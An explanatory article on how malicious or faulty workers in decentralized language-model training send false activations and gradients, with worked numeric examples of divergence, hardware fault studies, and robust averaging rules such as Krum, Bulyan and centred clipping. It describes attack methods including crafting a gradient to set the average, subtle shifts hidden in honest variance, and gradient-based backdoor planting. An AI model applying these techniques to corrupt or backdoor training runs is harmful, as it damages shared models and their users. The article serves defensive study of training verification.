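# Manipulated activations and gradients in distributed training: why unverified runs diverge and what verification prevents

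## How a training run is split across untrusted machines

Decentralized training spreads the training of one neural network across many computers that belong to different people and exchange intermediate results over the internet. Every participant depends on results that strangers send, and in the most open versions anyone can connect a machine.

Workers, the machines that each do part of the training computation, can ruin a run by sending false numbers. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) on a simulated network of 128 workers. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, ended at about 3.82 when all the workers were honest. It ended at 11.76 when some of them sent zeros in place of their results and nobody checked. The team works at Pluralis Research, which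 builds decentralized training systems and so has a commercial interest in the problem and in its own remedy.

### Reading a loss value

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The model's loss is the average over all positions. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at the next, its losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39.

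Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. In the small example it is 4, which means the model does as well as someone who guesses each time among four equally likely tokens. A loss of 3.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 46.

A model that has learned nothing might give each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, 1/*V*, which makes its loss ln *V* on any text. The model in the experiment follows the design of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.76. The run with the zeros ended at this level.

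Loss can rise above that level. A model that confidently gives the right tokens a probability of one in ten million has a loss of about 16. A loss of 3.82 does not indicate a good model either, since the run lasted 5,000 steps on roughly half a billion tokens, while a full-scale run uses a trillion or more. Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to because the scale is logarithmic, and an extra 0.1 raises the perplexity by about a tenth. From here on, a run "diverges" when its loss rises and stays far above that of an unattacked run, whether or not it grows without limit.

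### One training step

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. In the experiment each step used a batch of 96 passages of 1,024 tokens.

First, in the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's 16 layers in order. Each layer uses the numbers it receives to compute new ones, called activations, for the next layer. The fifth layer, for example, computes h₅ = f₅(h₄; θ₅), where h₄ is its input, θ₅ its weights and h₅ its output. The last layer's output is converted into predicted probabilities, which are used to compute the loss *L*.

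The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and works out, by the chain rule of calculus, how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. The fifth layer receives from the sixth the derivative of the loss with respect to h₅. From this it computes two things:

- the parameter gradient ∂L/∂θ₅, which gives the effect on the loss of changing the layer's own weights;
- the activation gradient ∂L/∂h₄, which gives the effect of changing the activations the layer received, and which the fourth layer needs in order to do its own part.

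If several machines have processed different passages, they now average their parameter gradients. Finally, the update moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In most large runs, the optimizer (the rule for the update) also takes earlier gradients into account, so it stores a summary of them called the optimizer state.

On one machine, all of this happens in the same memory. Methods for distributing it across several machines differ in where they split the computation, and so in which numbers the machines send each other. Those are the numbers an untrusted machine can falsify.

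### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, every worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes different passages. With eight workers, each computes a parameter gradient G for its share of the batch, and all of them update the parameters θ to θ − η × (G₁ + … + G₈)/8, where η is the step size. If the shares are equal, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

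Workers need to exchange only parameter gradients, but these contain one number for every weight. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, each worker sends 574 million numbers per step. The research group Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a typical home connection, uploading at 60 megabits a second, needs about ten minutes to synchronize a model of that size once. At that rate, the exchange alone would take about five weeks over 5,000 steps.

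Practitioners reduce communication by having each worker take many training steps alone and then send the total change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient, in compressed form. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), workers took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold.

Memory use is harder to reduce. Every participant must hold the whole model and its optimizer state, and the 72-billion-parameter model of Lidin and colleagues required each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main drawback of data parallelism for open networks, since few volunteers own such a server.

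### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism splits the model itself into stages, which are groups of consecutive layers, and each worker holds one stage. In the forward pass, a worker receives activations from the previous stage, applies its layers and sends the new activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, it receives activation gradients from the next stage and sends its own to the previous stage. Each worker only needs enough memory for its own stage, so a person with one consumer GPU can help train a model far too large to fit on it.

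A naive pipeline leaves most of its machines idle. In *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism*, Snewin and Ajanthan trace a batch through four GPUs and find only one busy at any moment. The usual remedy is to split the batch into microbatches, so the first stage can start on the second microbatch while the second stage works on the first one.

The first stage of the pipeline reads the text, and the last stage needs the same text to compute the loss. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps both stages on the machine that holds the data, while volunteers run the stages in between. Dolatabadi and colleagues likewise assume that honest workers run the first layer and the last two.

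The two methods combine into a grid. The experiment with the zeros used 128 workers, with 16 stages of one layer each and each stage copied on eight workers. Workers that hold the same stage and process different data are replicas of each other. For example, the third replica of stage 5 receives activations for 12 passages from the third replica of stage 4 and sends its output to the third replica of stage 6. In the backward pass, it receives an activation gradient from stage 6 and sends one to stage 4. It then averages its parameter gradient with those of the seven other replicas of stage 5, and all eight make the same update.

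A worker in the grid sends three moderately sized signals per step to different places, instead of the one very large signal that data parallelism sends to everybody. The model represents each token by 1,024 activations, so 12 passages of 1,024 tokens produce 12.6 million activations and as many activation gradients. The model's dimensions imply that a single middle stage has only about 11 million weights.

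### SWARM parallelism

A fixed grid suits a data centre. Over the internet, machines differ in speed and drop out without warning, and when one drops out, its whole row of the grid stops. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed rows with a new route for each microbatch. Each stage has a pool of workers, and coordinating programs called trainer nodes send the microbatches through the stages.

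A trainer node handles one microbatch from start to finish. It looks up in a shared directory which workers currently serve the first stage, picks one and sends it the data. When the activations come back, the trainer node forwards them to an available worker at the second stage, and repeats this through the last stage. It then goes through the stages in reverse with the activation gradients. Because the trainer node keeps the activations from the forward pass, a different worker can do a stage's backward pass. The workers add up parameter gradients, and at intervals the workers at each stage average them and update their weights. A new worker downloads the current weights and optimizer state from workers already at its stage.

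Trainer nodes need no GPU, and in the original design participants ran them on their own machines. Dolatabadi and colleagues instead assume that the run's coordinator also operates the trainer nodes. Much of the later argument about verification depends on this assumption.

SWARM parallelism handles machine failures well. If a worker does not respond, the trainer node drops it for a few minutes and sends the microbatch to another worker in the pool. But the trainer node does not drop a worker that responds promptly with wrong numbers. It also sends more microbatches to workers that return them faster, so a worker can get more of them by skipping the computation.

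### What a worker can falsify

The table lists the signals that leave a worker under each scheme, with their size in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

| Scheme | Signal | Who uses it next | Numbers per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Parameter gradient (or pseudo-gradient) of the whole model | All workers, through the average | 574 million before compression |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations | The worker at the next stage | 12.6 million |
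| | Activation gradients | The worker at the previous stage | 12.6 million |
| Grid of stages and replicas | Activations and activation gradients, as above | The neighbours in the same row | 12.6 million each |
| | Parameter gradient of one stage | The other replicas of that stage, through the average | About 11 million |
| SWARM parallelism | Activations and activation gradients | A trainer node, then any worker at the neighbouring stage | 4.2 million each for a microbatch of four passages, before compression |
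| | Parameter gradient of one stage | The pool at that stage, through the average | About 11 million |
| | Weights and optimizer state | Newcomers to the stage | Several times the number of weights |

A manipulated signal is an activation or gradient that differs from what honest computation would have produced. A malicious worker is one that sends such signals, for whatever reason. It may pass correct activations forward and falsify only its parameter gradient, or the reverse. Its neighbours in a pipeline cannot easily detect this. The worker at stage 6, for example, receives 12.6 million numbers from stage 5 but cannot recompute them because it has no copy of stage 5's weights.

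### Why people train this way, and why some would cheat

Cost is the usual reason for accepting the risk of untrusted machines. Large models are trained on clusters of thousands of GPUs joined by very fast links, and few organizations can afford one. Ryabinin and colleagues point to cheaper options, including hardware that volunteers already own and cloud machines that sell for a half to a tenth of the normal price but that the provider may withdraw at any time. Many advocates also want large models that no big company controls.

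*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes runs that one large company spreads over its own data centres from community runs over the internet. The trust problem described here arises in community runs, which involve strangers. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest community runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used for the leading models of the day, though their scale had been growing about 20-fold a year, against about fivefold for frontier training.

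Dolatabadi and colleagues put sabotage first among the threats to such runs, where someone wants the run to fail and sends whatever will do the most damage. Their experiments concentrate on this case. They also name less obvious aims, such as planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

The other main motive is to collect money, or a share in the finished model, for work not done. Several open networks pay participants in cryptocurrency tokens. The system of Quinque and colleagues pays workers according to the number of backward passes they complete, so without checks an operator could return made-up numbers, leave the GPU idle and still collect. Its validators therefore rerun part of the work. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes two similar tricks in a data-parallel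 run where everyone can see all the pseudo-gradients. A participant can copy another's pseudo-gradient and submit it before the deadline, or register several times and submit the same one under each name. According to the paper, participants may also send faulty results in good faith while trying to improve their own scores.

An operator who only wants to be paid for an idle machine can damage the model without meaning to. Sending zeros is an obvious choice for such an operator because it takes no computation, and it took the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.76.

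## How false activations and gradients make the loss diverge

One false number can reverse an update, so that it raises the loss instead of lowering it. A model with three weights shows this. Stage 1 multiplies the input x by a, stage 2 multiplies the result by b, and stage 3 multiplies that by c, so the prediction is y = c·b·a·x. The target is 2 and the loss is L = ½(y − 2)². At the start a, b, c and x all equal 1, so the prediction is 1 and the loss is 0.5. Each stage has eight replicas, which all process the same example to keep the arithmetic short.

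### One update, worked through

When every worker is honest, stage 3 computes an error y − 2 = −1. It multiplies the error by the activation it received to get the gradient of c, −1 × 1 = −1, and by c to get the activation gradient it sends back to stage 2, also −1. Stage 2 does the same with this value and its own weight b, and stage 1 then computes the gradient of a. All of these gradients are −1. The eight replicas compute the same gradients, so the averages are also −1, and with a step size of 0.1 each weight rises from 1 to 1.1. The prediction rises to 1.331 and the loss falls to 0.224.

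Suppose one of the eight replicas of stage 2 sends 10 forward instead of 1. The stage 3 replica in the same row computes correctly, but on the wrong input. It predicts 10, finds an error of 8, computes a gradient of 8 × 10 = 80 for c and sends 8 back. The 8 passes through stage 2 to stage 1, where it gives a gradient of 8 for a. The other seven rows still produce gradients of −1 for every weight, so the average for c is (80 − 7)/8 = 9.125 and the average for a is (8 − 7)/8 = 0.125. The average for b is also 0.125 if the malicious worker computes its own gradient from the 8 it received. All three weights shrink when they should have grown. c falls from 1 to 0.0875 in a single step, and the loss rises to 1.83.

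The same worker could instead send the correct activation forward and falsify only the gradient it sends back, say +10 instead of the correct −1. This doesn't affect c's gradient, which stage 3 has already computed. The average gradient for a becomes (10 − 7)/8 = 0.375, so a moves the wrong way, while b and c rise to 1.1 as before. The loss still falls, but less than in the honest run.

| | All honest | One false activation (10) | One false activation gradient (+10) |
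|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient of a | −1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Average gradient of b | −1 | 0.125 | −1 |
| Average gradient of c | −1 | 9.125 | −1 |
| New a, b, c | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.9875, 0.9875, 0.0875 | 0.9625, 1.1, 1.1 |
| New prediction | 1.331 | 0.085 | 1.165 |
| New loss | 0.224 | 1.833 | 0.349 |

The false activation distorts the gradient for c so much because it enters that gradient twice, through the error and as a factor. The gradient therefore grows roughly with the square of the false number. If the worker had sent 100, the average gradient for c would have been about 1,224.

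### How far a false signal reaches

In a pipeline of 16 stages, a false activation from stage 5 changes the activations of stages 6 to 16 in its row, and therefore the loss on the passages that row is processing. Backpropagation starts from that wrong loss, so all 16 stages compute their parameter gradients from corrupted values. A false activation gradient from stage 5 passes only to earlier stages, so it corrupts the parameter gradients of stages 1 to 4.

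Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons why falsified activations often did more harm in their runs than falsified activation gradients. One is this difference in reach. The other is that activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, so an attacker who alters them can introduce a larger disturbance.

How far a false value spreads does not alone determine the damage, though. Workers that sent ones backward did more damage than workers that sent ones forward (final losses of 10.63 and 7.78), probably because a one is much larger than an ordinary activation gradient. Zeros sent backward did little damage, and the three-weight model shows why. If one replica of stage 2 sends back 0, the average gradient of a is −7/8, which is slightly too small in magnitude but has the correct sign.

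When a stage sends only zeros forward, the later stages also output zeros, because the layers of a Llama-type model have no constant terms. The last stage then gives every token the same probability, so any passage on that route gets the uniform-guessing loss of 11.76, however good the weights of the honest stages are. The attacked run ended at this value on all three datasets that the Pluralis team tried, so part of that loss may come from the zeros sent forward rather than from ruined weights.

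### Dilution and amplification

Averaging over replicas reduces the effect of a false contribution. In the three-weight model, the false activation changed one replica's gradient of c by 81 but changed the average over eight replicas by only 10.1. However, the layers between the attacker and the loss can magnify the disturbance.

Dolatabadi and colleagues put the two effects into one bound. If a share γ of the replicas at a stage is malicious and each shifts its activations by at most ε, the stage's averaged parameter gradient changes by at most

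γ × G × ε.

The amplification factor G is the most that the stage's output can change per unit of change in its weights, multiplied by the most that each later stage can amplify a change in its input. In the three-weight model, γ is 1/8, ε is 10 − 1 = 9 and G is 1, so the bound is 1.125. The average gradient of b moved by exactly this much, from −1 to 0.125.

Disturbances can grow most in deep models because the amplification factors of successive stages multiply. Stage 5 of 16 has 11 stages after it. If each can amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.2, together they can amplify it 7.4-fold, and at a factor of 1.5 they can amplify it about 86-fold. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that early stages are usually the most vulnerable and should be monitored most closely.

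The bound holds only if the disturbance is small enough for the network to respond in proportion to it, which rules out a vector of ones or random numbers. It also assumes a fixed limit on how much each stage can amplify a change. It covers only the weights of the attacked stage, and the gradient of c, one stage later, moved nine times as far as the gradient of b.

The formula also counts each later stage only once, although the disturbance passes through it twice, forward to the loss and then back. With c = 2 instead of 1, the formula gives a maximum change of 2.25 in the average gradient of b, but the actual change is 4.5. The formula therefore indicates what makes an attack stronger, but it is not a reliable upper bound on the attack's effect. The paper's convergence theorem builds on this formula.

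### What gradient clipping and AdamW limit

Most large training runs already have two safeguards against extreme gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues used both, and their unprotected runs diverged all the same.

Gradient clipping limits the length ‖g‖ of the vector formed by all the parameter gradients. If ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold τ, clipping multiplies every gradient by τ/‖g‖, which keeps the vector's direction. Under the false activation, the averaged gradients in the three-weight model have a length of 9.13. With a threshold of 1, the value Dolatabadi and colleagues used, c falls only to 0.90 and the loss rises to 0.61 instead of 1.83, but the update still goes in the wrong direction. Clipping also shrinks the contributions of the seven honest replicas by the same factor of about nine, because it acts after the averaging.

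AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With common settings, and leaving out a few details, each step computes:

- m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g
- v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²
- weight ← weight − η·m/√v

Dividing by √v makes a typical step about as large as η whatever the scale of the gradients, which protects against a single extreme value. If one gradient is 1,000 times its usual size, m rises to about 100 times normal and √v to about 32 times, so the weight moves by roughly three ordinary steps.

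The momentum m keeps pushing the weight in the false direction for some time, moving it about as far as 30 ordinary steps would. The inflated √v takes about 1,400 steps to halve, and the weight responds only weakly to correct gradients until √v has come down.

AdamW can also amplify small errors. Under the false activation, the average gradient of *a* was 0.125, an eighth of the honest size, with the wrong sign. Plain gradient descent would move *a* only slightly. But if the attack lasts long enough for *v* to adjust, AdamW divides 0.125 by 0.125 and takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction, so dilution no longer helps much once an attack has flipped the sign of the average.

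In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested both safeguards against errors with a different cause: silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. They simulated it by flipping single bits in the matrix multiplications of a GPU training small Llama-type models.

- With clipping switched off, one corrupted gradient drove v to infinity. Dividing by infinity gives a step of zero, so the affected weights froze and training stalled.
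- With clipping on, training continued, but the loss jumped again and again.
- When the length ‖g‖ itself became infinite, the clipping factor τ/‖g‖ became zero. Clipping then erased every gradient in the model, and the optimizer moved on old momentum alone.

Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in data-parallel training one replica could trigger the last effect for all replicas, and thousands of machines would lose a whole step's work. They ran their experiments on a single GPU and did not test this. If nobody checks for such values, a malicious worker could try to trigger the effect deliberately with a few very large numbers.

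### Why the damage outlasts the false signal

Because all replicas of a stage make the same update, none keeps a clean copy of the weights. A worker that joins later downloads the damaged weights, along with an optimizer state that still carries the false gradients.

The next honest step starts from the damaged weights. Suppose the malicious worker in the three-weight model sends its 10 once and every worker is honest afterwards. The loss falls from 1.83 to 1.49, 1.13, 0.75 and 0.39, so it takes four honest steps to get below the 0.5 it had before the attack.

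Whether a run recovers therefore depends on how often false activations or gradients occur. Altenbernd and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps and varied how often they injected a fault. The loss was 4.30 both without faults and with a fault in one step out of a thousand. It rose to 4.33 at one in a hundred, 4.77 at one in ten, and 7.38 with a fault in every step, which left the optimizer no clean steps in which to repair the damage.

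*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023), an early study of deliberate attacks on pipeline parallelism, also shows the effect of attack frequency. In its experiments, an attacker took over a randomly chosen middle stage in some iterations while existing models were being fine-tuned. The attacker either flipped the sign of the activations or replaced the activation gradients with random noise. When the attacks occurred in 30% of iterations, the results were mixed. Some models ended with a perplexity no worse than that of the clean run, which the paper attributes partly to overfitting in the clean run, but the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model went from 53 to 989 on one dataset. At 70%, the damage was usually severe. The perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model went from 41 to about 3,580 under either attack,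 equivalent to a rise in loss from 3.7 to 8.2.

### Errors from faulty hardware

Faulty chips also corrupt activations and gradients, without anyone intending it. These errors are common enough to matter in large runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to them in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests. They trained the same model in lockstep on each faulty machine and a healthy one. Some individual results were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, but the whole parameter gradient never differed from the correct one by more than 5.1% of its length. During pretraining, the faulty machines' loss curves were almost indistinguishable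 from the healthy machine's.

The weights still drifted apart. One machine made no errors until step 450, after which its weights quickly moved away from the healthy machine's. Most of the faulty machines drifted at similar rates even though their error rates were very different. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only shifts training onto a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap. On this evidence, the drift led to different models of about the same quality.

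Faults did more harm in fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions, the loss spiked on several faulty machines. On machines where the spike came mid-run, training recovered and the model finished with normal accuracy. On one machine the spike came near the end, and accuracy on the test questions was zero, compared with 91% on the healthy machine.

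Where an error enters also affects how long its effects last. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors at many points inside one layer of two small language models, corrupting 100,000 numbers in 1% of the steps. The errors that caused the largest immediate jumps in loss mostly faded. The most lasting damage from the forward pass came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to at each position. These errors hardly changed the loss at first, but they altered what the model attended to, which biased later updates. Checking only for sudden jumps in the loss would miss them.

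The hardware studies seem to contradict the rule that false activations do the most damage. Altenbernd and colleagues found measurable effects on the loss almost only when they injected faults into the backward pass, and Xia and colleagues found that backward errors were harmful almost wherever they entered. This is probably because a hardware fault corrupts only a small fraction of the numbers. Normalization and later layers can absorb a few wrong activations, whereas a wrong gradient goes more directly into the update. Gradients are also usually tiny, and in the format used for training, flipping one bit in a tiny number can multiply it by 65,536 or even by four billion. A malicious worker, however, can replace all 12.6 million activations it sends and choose their values.

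### Spikes, plateaus, overflow and drift

A corrupted run can fail in several ways that look different on a plot of the loss. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found examples of each by simulating permanent GPU faults while training GPT-2 models.

In the mildest case, the loss spikes and then recovers. A fault produces a result that is not a valid number, the training software skips that step and halves the factor by which it scales the loss, and the loss returns to its normal course. This works as long as such faults are rare.

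If numerical overflows become frequent, the scaling factor collapses, the software skips so many steps that the optimizer effectively stops, and the loss climbs steadily. Overflow also caused the frozen weights that Altenbernd and colleagues saw without clipping.

In a lasting plateau, the loss levels off far above normal while the numbers stay valid and training continues. The attacked runs of Dolatabadi and colleagues often ended this way, with a loss between 7.67 and 7.78 whether workers sent ones, random numbers or activations from a hundred steps earlier. The narrow range suggests a common cause. Later stages that receive no useful information about the text can still learn how frequent each token is, and that knowledge alone would give roughly this loss.

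Slow drift is the hardest effect to notice. In one group of runs in *LLM-PRISM*, small biases built up without spikes or invalid numbers, and the loss settled somewhat above that of the fault-free run. In experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, faults in about one step in a hundred, each lasting up to five steps, left a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 3.34 instead of 3.26 after 10,000 steps. Across the three model sizes they tested, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps.

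### Cascades

The false activation in the three-weight model also makes honest workers look malicious. The honest replica of stage 3 reported a gradient of 80 for c when its seven peers reported −1, and the honest replica of stage 1 reported 8. Anyone comparing replicas would suspect these two, while the malicious worker at stage 2 could report −1 for b and look normal.

A false activation disrupts the computations of honest workers at later stages, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call a cascading effect. These workers cannot protect themselves because, as Lu and colleagues note, they have nothing to compare their input with. The source is harder to find when the disturbance starts small, because later layers can magnify it until it becomes conspicuous several stages away from the worker that caused it. A false activation gradient affects honest workers at earlier stages in the same way.

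In a fixed grid, the cascade stays within one row until the replicas average their gradients, so a single malicious worker can discredit at most the other workers in its row. SWARM parallelism uses random routes, so one malicious worker's output can over time reach every worker at the later stages. It can also distort the running averages that the trainer nodes would use to judge what is normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that an undetected attacker could thereby lead all the trainer nodes to flag every honest worker at a stage. They leave the question of how cascades interact with random routing to future work.

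Because corruption cascades through the stages, most of the parameter gradients that a stage averages can be wrong even when most of its workers are honest. Suppose that one of the eight workers at each of 12 stages always sends false activations. A microbatch on a random route has only a (7/8)¹² chance, about 20%, of avoiding all the attackers. The other 80% of microbatches produce corrupted gradients at every stage they pass through. Even in a fixed grid, eight malicious workers are enough to corrupt all eight rows if each is in a different row.

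## The case for robust averaging of parameter gradients

Most research on malicious workers concerns the step where replicas average their parameter gradients. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything, whether it is faulty or hostile. The name comes from a thought experiment about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

The argument for robust averaging starts from the expectation that replicas in data-parallel training will compute similar gradients, because they hold the same weights and draw their passages at random from the same data. Honest gradients should therefore cluster around the true gradient, the one that all the data together would give. Robust averaging combines them using a rule that can limit the influence of any gradient far from this cluster, without identifying who sent it. It works only if fewer than half the replicas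 are malicious, because otherwise the false gradients could form the cluster themselves.

### Why a plain average fails

A short proof by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, shows why the plain average has to go. Suppose a server combines the workers' gradients V₁ to Vₙ in any fixed proportions, F = λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where no λ is zero. The last worker is malicious and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

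Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

When the server sums the gradients, the honest workers' terms cancel and the aggregate F equals U, the vector the malicious worker chose. A single worker can therefore set the update to any value, however many honest workers there are.

In the three-weight model, seven honest replicas report −1 for a weight. An attacker who wants the average to be 5 sends 47, since (47 − 7)/8 = 5. To hit the target exactly, the attacker must know the other gradients, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that it does. An attacker without this knowledge can dominate the average by sending one enormous number. Clipping the average afterwards limits its length, but the attacker still controls its direction.

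### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding workers can defeat the obvious alternative of using the gradient closest to all the others. One worker sends an extreme gradient that moves the average of all the gradients far from the honest ones. The other sends exactly that average, which the rule selects because it has the smallest total squared distance to the gradients.

Their own rule, Krum, counts only near neighbours. With n workers, of whom at most f are malicious, it works as follows:

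1. For each gradient, compute the squared distance to every other gradient.
2. Add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The sum is the gradient's score.
3. Update the weights with the gradient that has the lowest score, and discard the rest.

With eight replicas and f = 2, each score adds up four distances. For one weight, the six honest replicas report gradients that average −1. Replica 8 sends 100, and replica 7 sends 13.43, the average of all eight values.

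| Replica | Gradient | Squared distance to all others | Krum score (four nearest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 10,527 | 1.19 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 10,456 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 10,410 | 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 10,387 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.8 | 10,364 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 10,319 | 0.65 |
| 7 (malicious) | 13.43 | 8,744 | 813 |
| 8 (malicious) | 100 | 68,701 | 37,956 |

The closest-to-all rule picks replica 7, but Krum picks replica 4, whose −0.9 is close to the honest average. Only one other replica is dishonest, so at least three of replica 7's four nearest neighbours must be honest, and they are all far away. Krum can therefore pick a false gradient only if it lies close to honest ones.

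Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice points, on average, in roughly the right direction if 2f + 2 < n and the honest gradients are accurate enough. A group of eight replicas can thus tolerate two malicious ones. For that case, the accuracy condition requires the typical error of an honest gradient to be less than about a sixth of the true gradient's length. The honest values in the table have a typical error of about 0.3 around −1, so the theorem does not cover this example, although Krum chose well. Each replica would have to process about four times as many passages to meet the condition. The condition also fails once the true gradient becomes small compared with the noise, so the proof guarantees only that the weights reach a region where the loss is almost flat.

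Krum discards seven gradients out of eight, which wastes most of the honest work. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. A slightly altered version of MultiKrum in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tolerates any number of malicious workers below half, so up to three out of eight.

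### Bulyan and centred clipping

Krum measures distance over all the weights together, so in a large model it can accept a gradient with a huge error in one entry. If an honest gradient for a stage with 11 million weights is typically off by σ in each entry, its distance from the true gradient is √11,000,000 × σ, or about 3,300σ. A malicious worker could send the honest average with a single entry shifted by 3,000σ and still be closer to the centre than the honest replicas' gradients.

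*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) describes this weakness and proposes Bulyan to repair it. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the gradient selected each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. Then, for each weight, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. This second step discards the entry shifted by 3,000σ. Bulyan has a stricter limit, n ≥ 4f + 3, so eight replicas can tolerate only one malicious worker, and tolerating two requires eleven replicas.

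Centred clipping, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced, discards nobody. It starts from a reference point v, usually the result of the previous step, and limits how far each gradient gᵢ can pull away from it:

new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (gᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖).

A gradient within a distance τ of v counts in full, and one farther away counts as if it were exactly τ away. With v = −1 and τ = 0.5, the two malicious gradients in the table each pull by 0.5 instead of 14.4 and 101, and the result is −0.875. The rule takes little compute because it compares each gradient with one reference point instead of with every other gradient. However, it depends on choosing τ well. If τ is too small, the rule also cuts back honest gradients, and if it is too large, false ones gain influence.

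Two simpler rules give similar results on the same numbers. The median is −0.85, and a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values is −0.825. The average of the honest values is −1, so every rule's result is shifted slightly toward the attackers' values. One such error has little effect, but an attacker can try to cause it at every step.

### Small deviations inside honest variance

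*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this leftover error. All the malicious workers send the same vector, whose value for each weight is a fixed number z of standard deviations from the honest mean. They can estimate the mean and standard deviation from their own share of the data, so they don't need to see the honest gradients.

The attackers choose z so that a few honest workers probably lie even farther from the mean. If 24 of 50 workers are malicious, they need two honest workers beyond them to control the median. About 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so they can shift every weight by nearly 1.75σ. By the same formula, three malicious replicas out of eight can shift each weight by 0.67σ. Krum is also vulnerable, because honest gradients are typically off by a full σ in each weight.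 The malicious vector is closer to the centre, so Krum tends to select it.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 51 workers and a network of about a million weights. Without an attack the network reached 59.6% accuracy. In the sabotage runs, about 20% of the workers shifted every weight by one standard deviation. In the backdoor runs, 24% of the workers used much smaller shifts to make the network assign any picture with a bright square in its corner to one chosen class.

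| Averaging rule | Share of accuracy lost to sabotage | Accuracy with backdoor | Marked pictures misclassified as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the false contributions, so a 1σ shift by a fifth of the workers moved the result by only 0.2σ. This doesn't justify going back to it because, as Baruch and colleagues point out, an attacker could use one machine to send huge values in case the server uses a plain average, and the rest for the subtle attack.

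### Using the history of each worker

Karimireddy and colleagues accept that the attack works and respond by changing what the server looks at. They prove that any rule that treats each step separately can fail to reach the optimum, even on simple problems, because attackers can hide a small bias in the noise at every step.

An honest replica's errors point in random directions and largely cancel, so after 100 steps their sum in any one weight is typically about 10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the error in one step. An attacker who shifts that weight by 0.67σ in the same direction at every step accumulates a bias of 67σ over the same period.

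Karimireddy and colleagues use this in a simple way. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients, called worker momentum, and sends that instead of its latest gradient. If the newest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average, the honest noise falls to about 23% of its former size, while a constant bias keeps its full size. The shift of 0.67σ is now almost three of the new, smaller standard deviations from the honest mean. A malicious worker can still send whatever it likes, but it has to stay within a much narrower range to go unnoticed. They prove that training converges when a suitable robust rule combines the workers' momentum.

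The proof assumes that the same workers are malicious throughout. If attackers could change places with honest workers at every step, the impossibility result would apply to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants beforehand, which fits poorly with a network that anyone can join.

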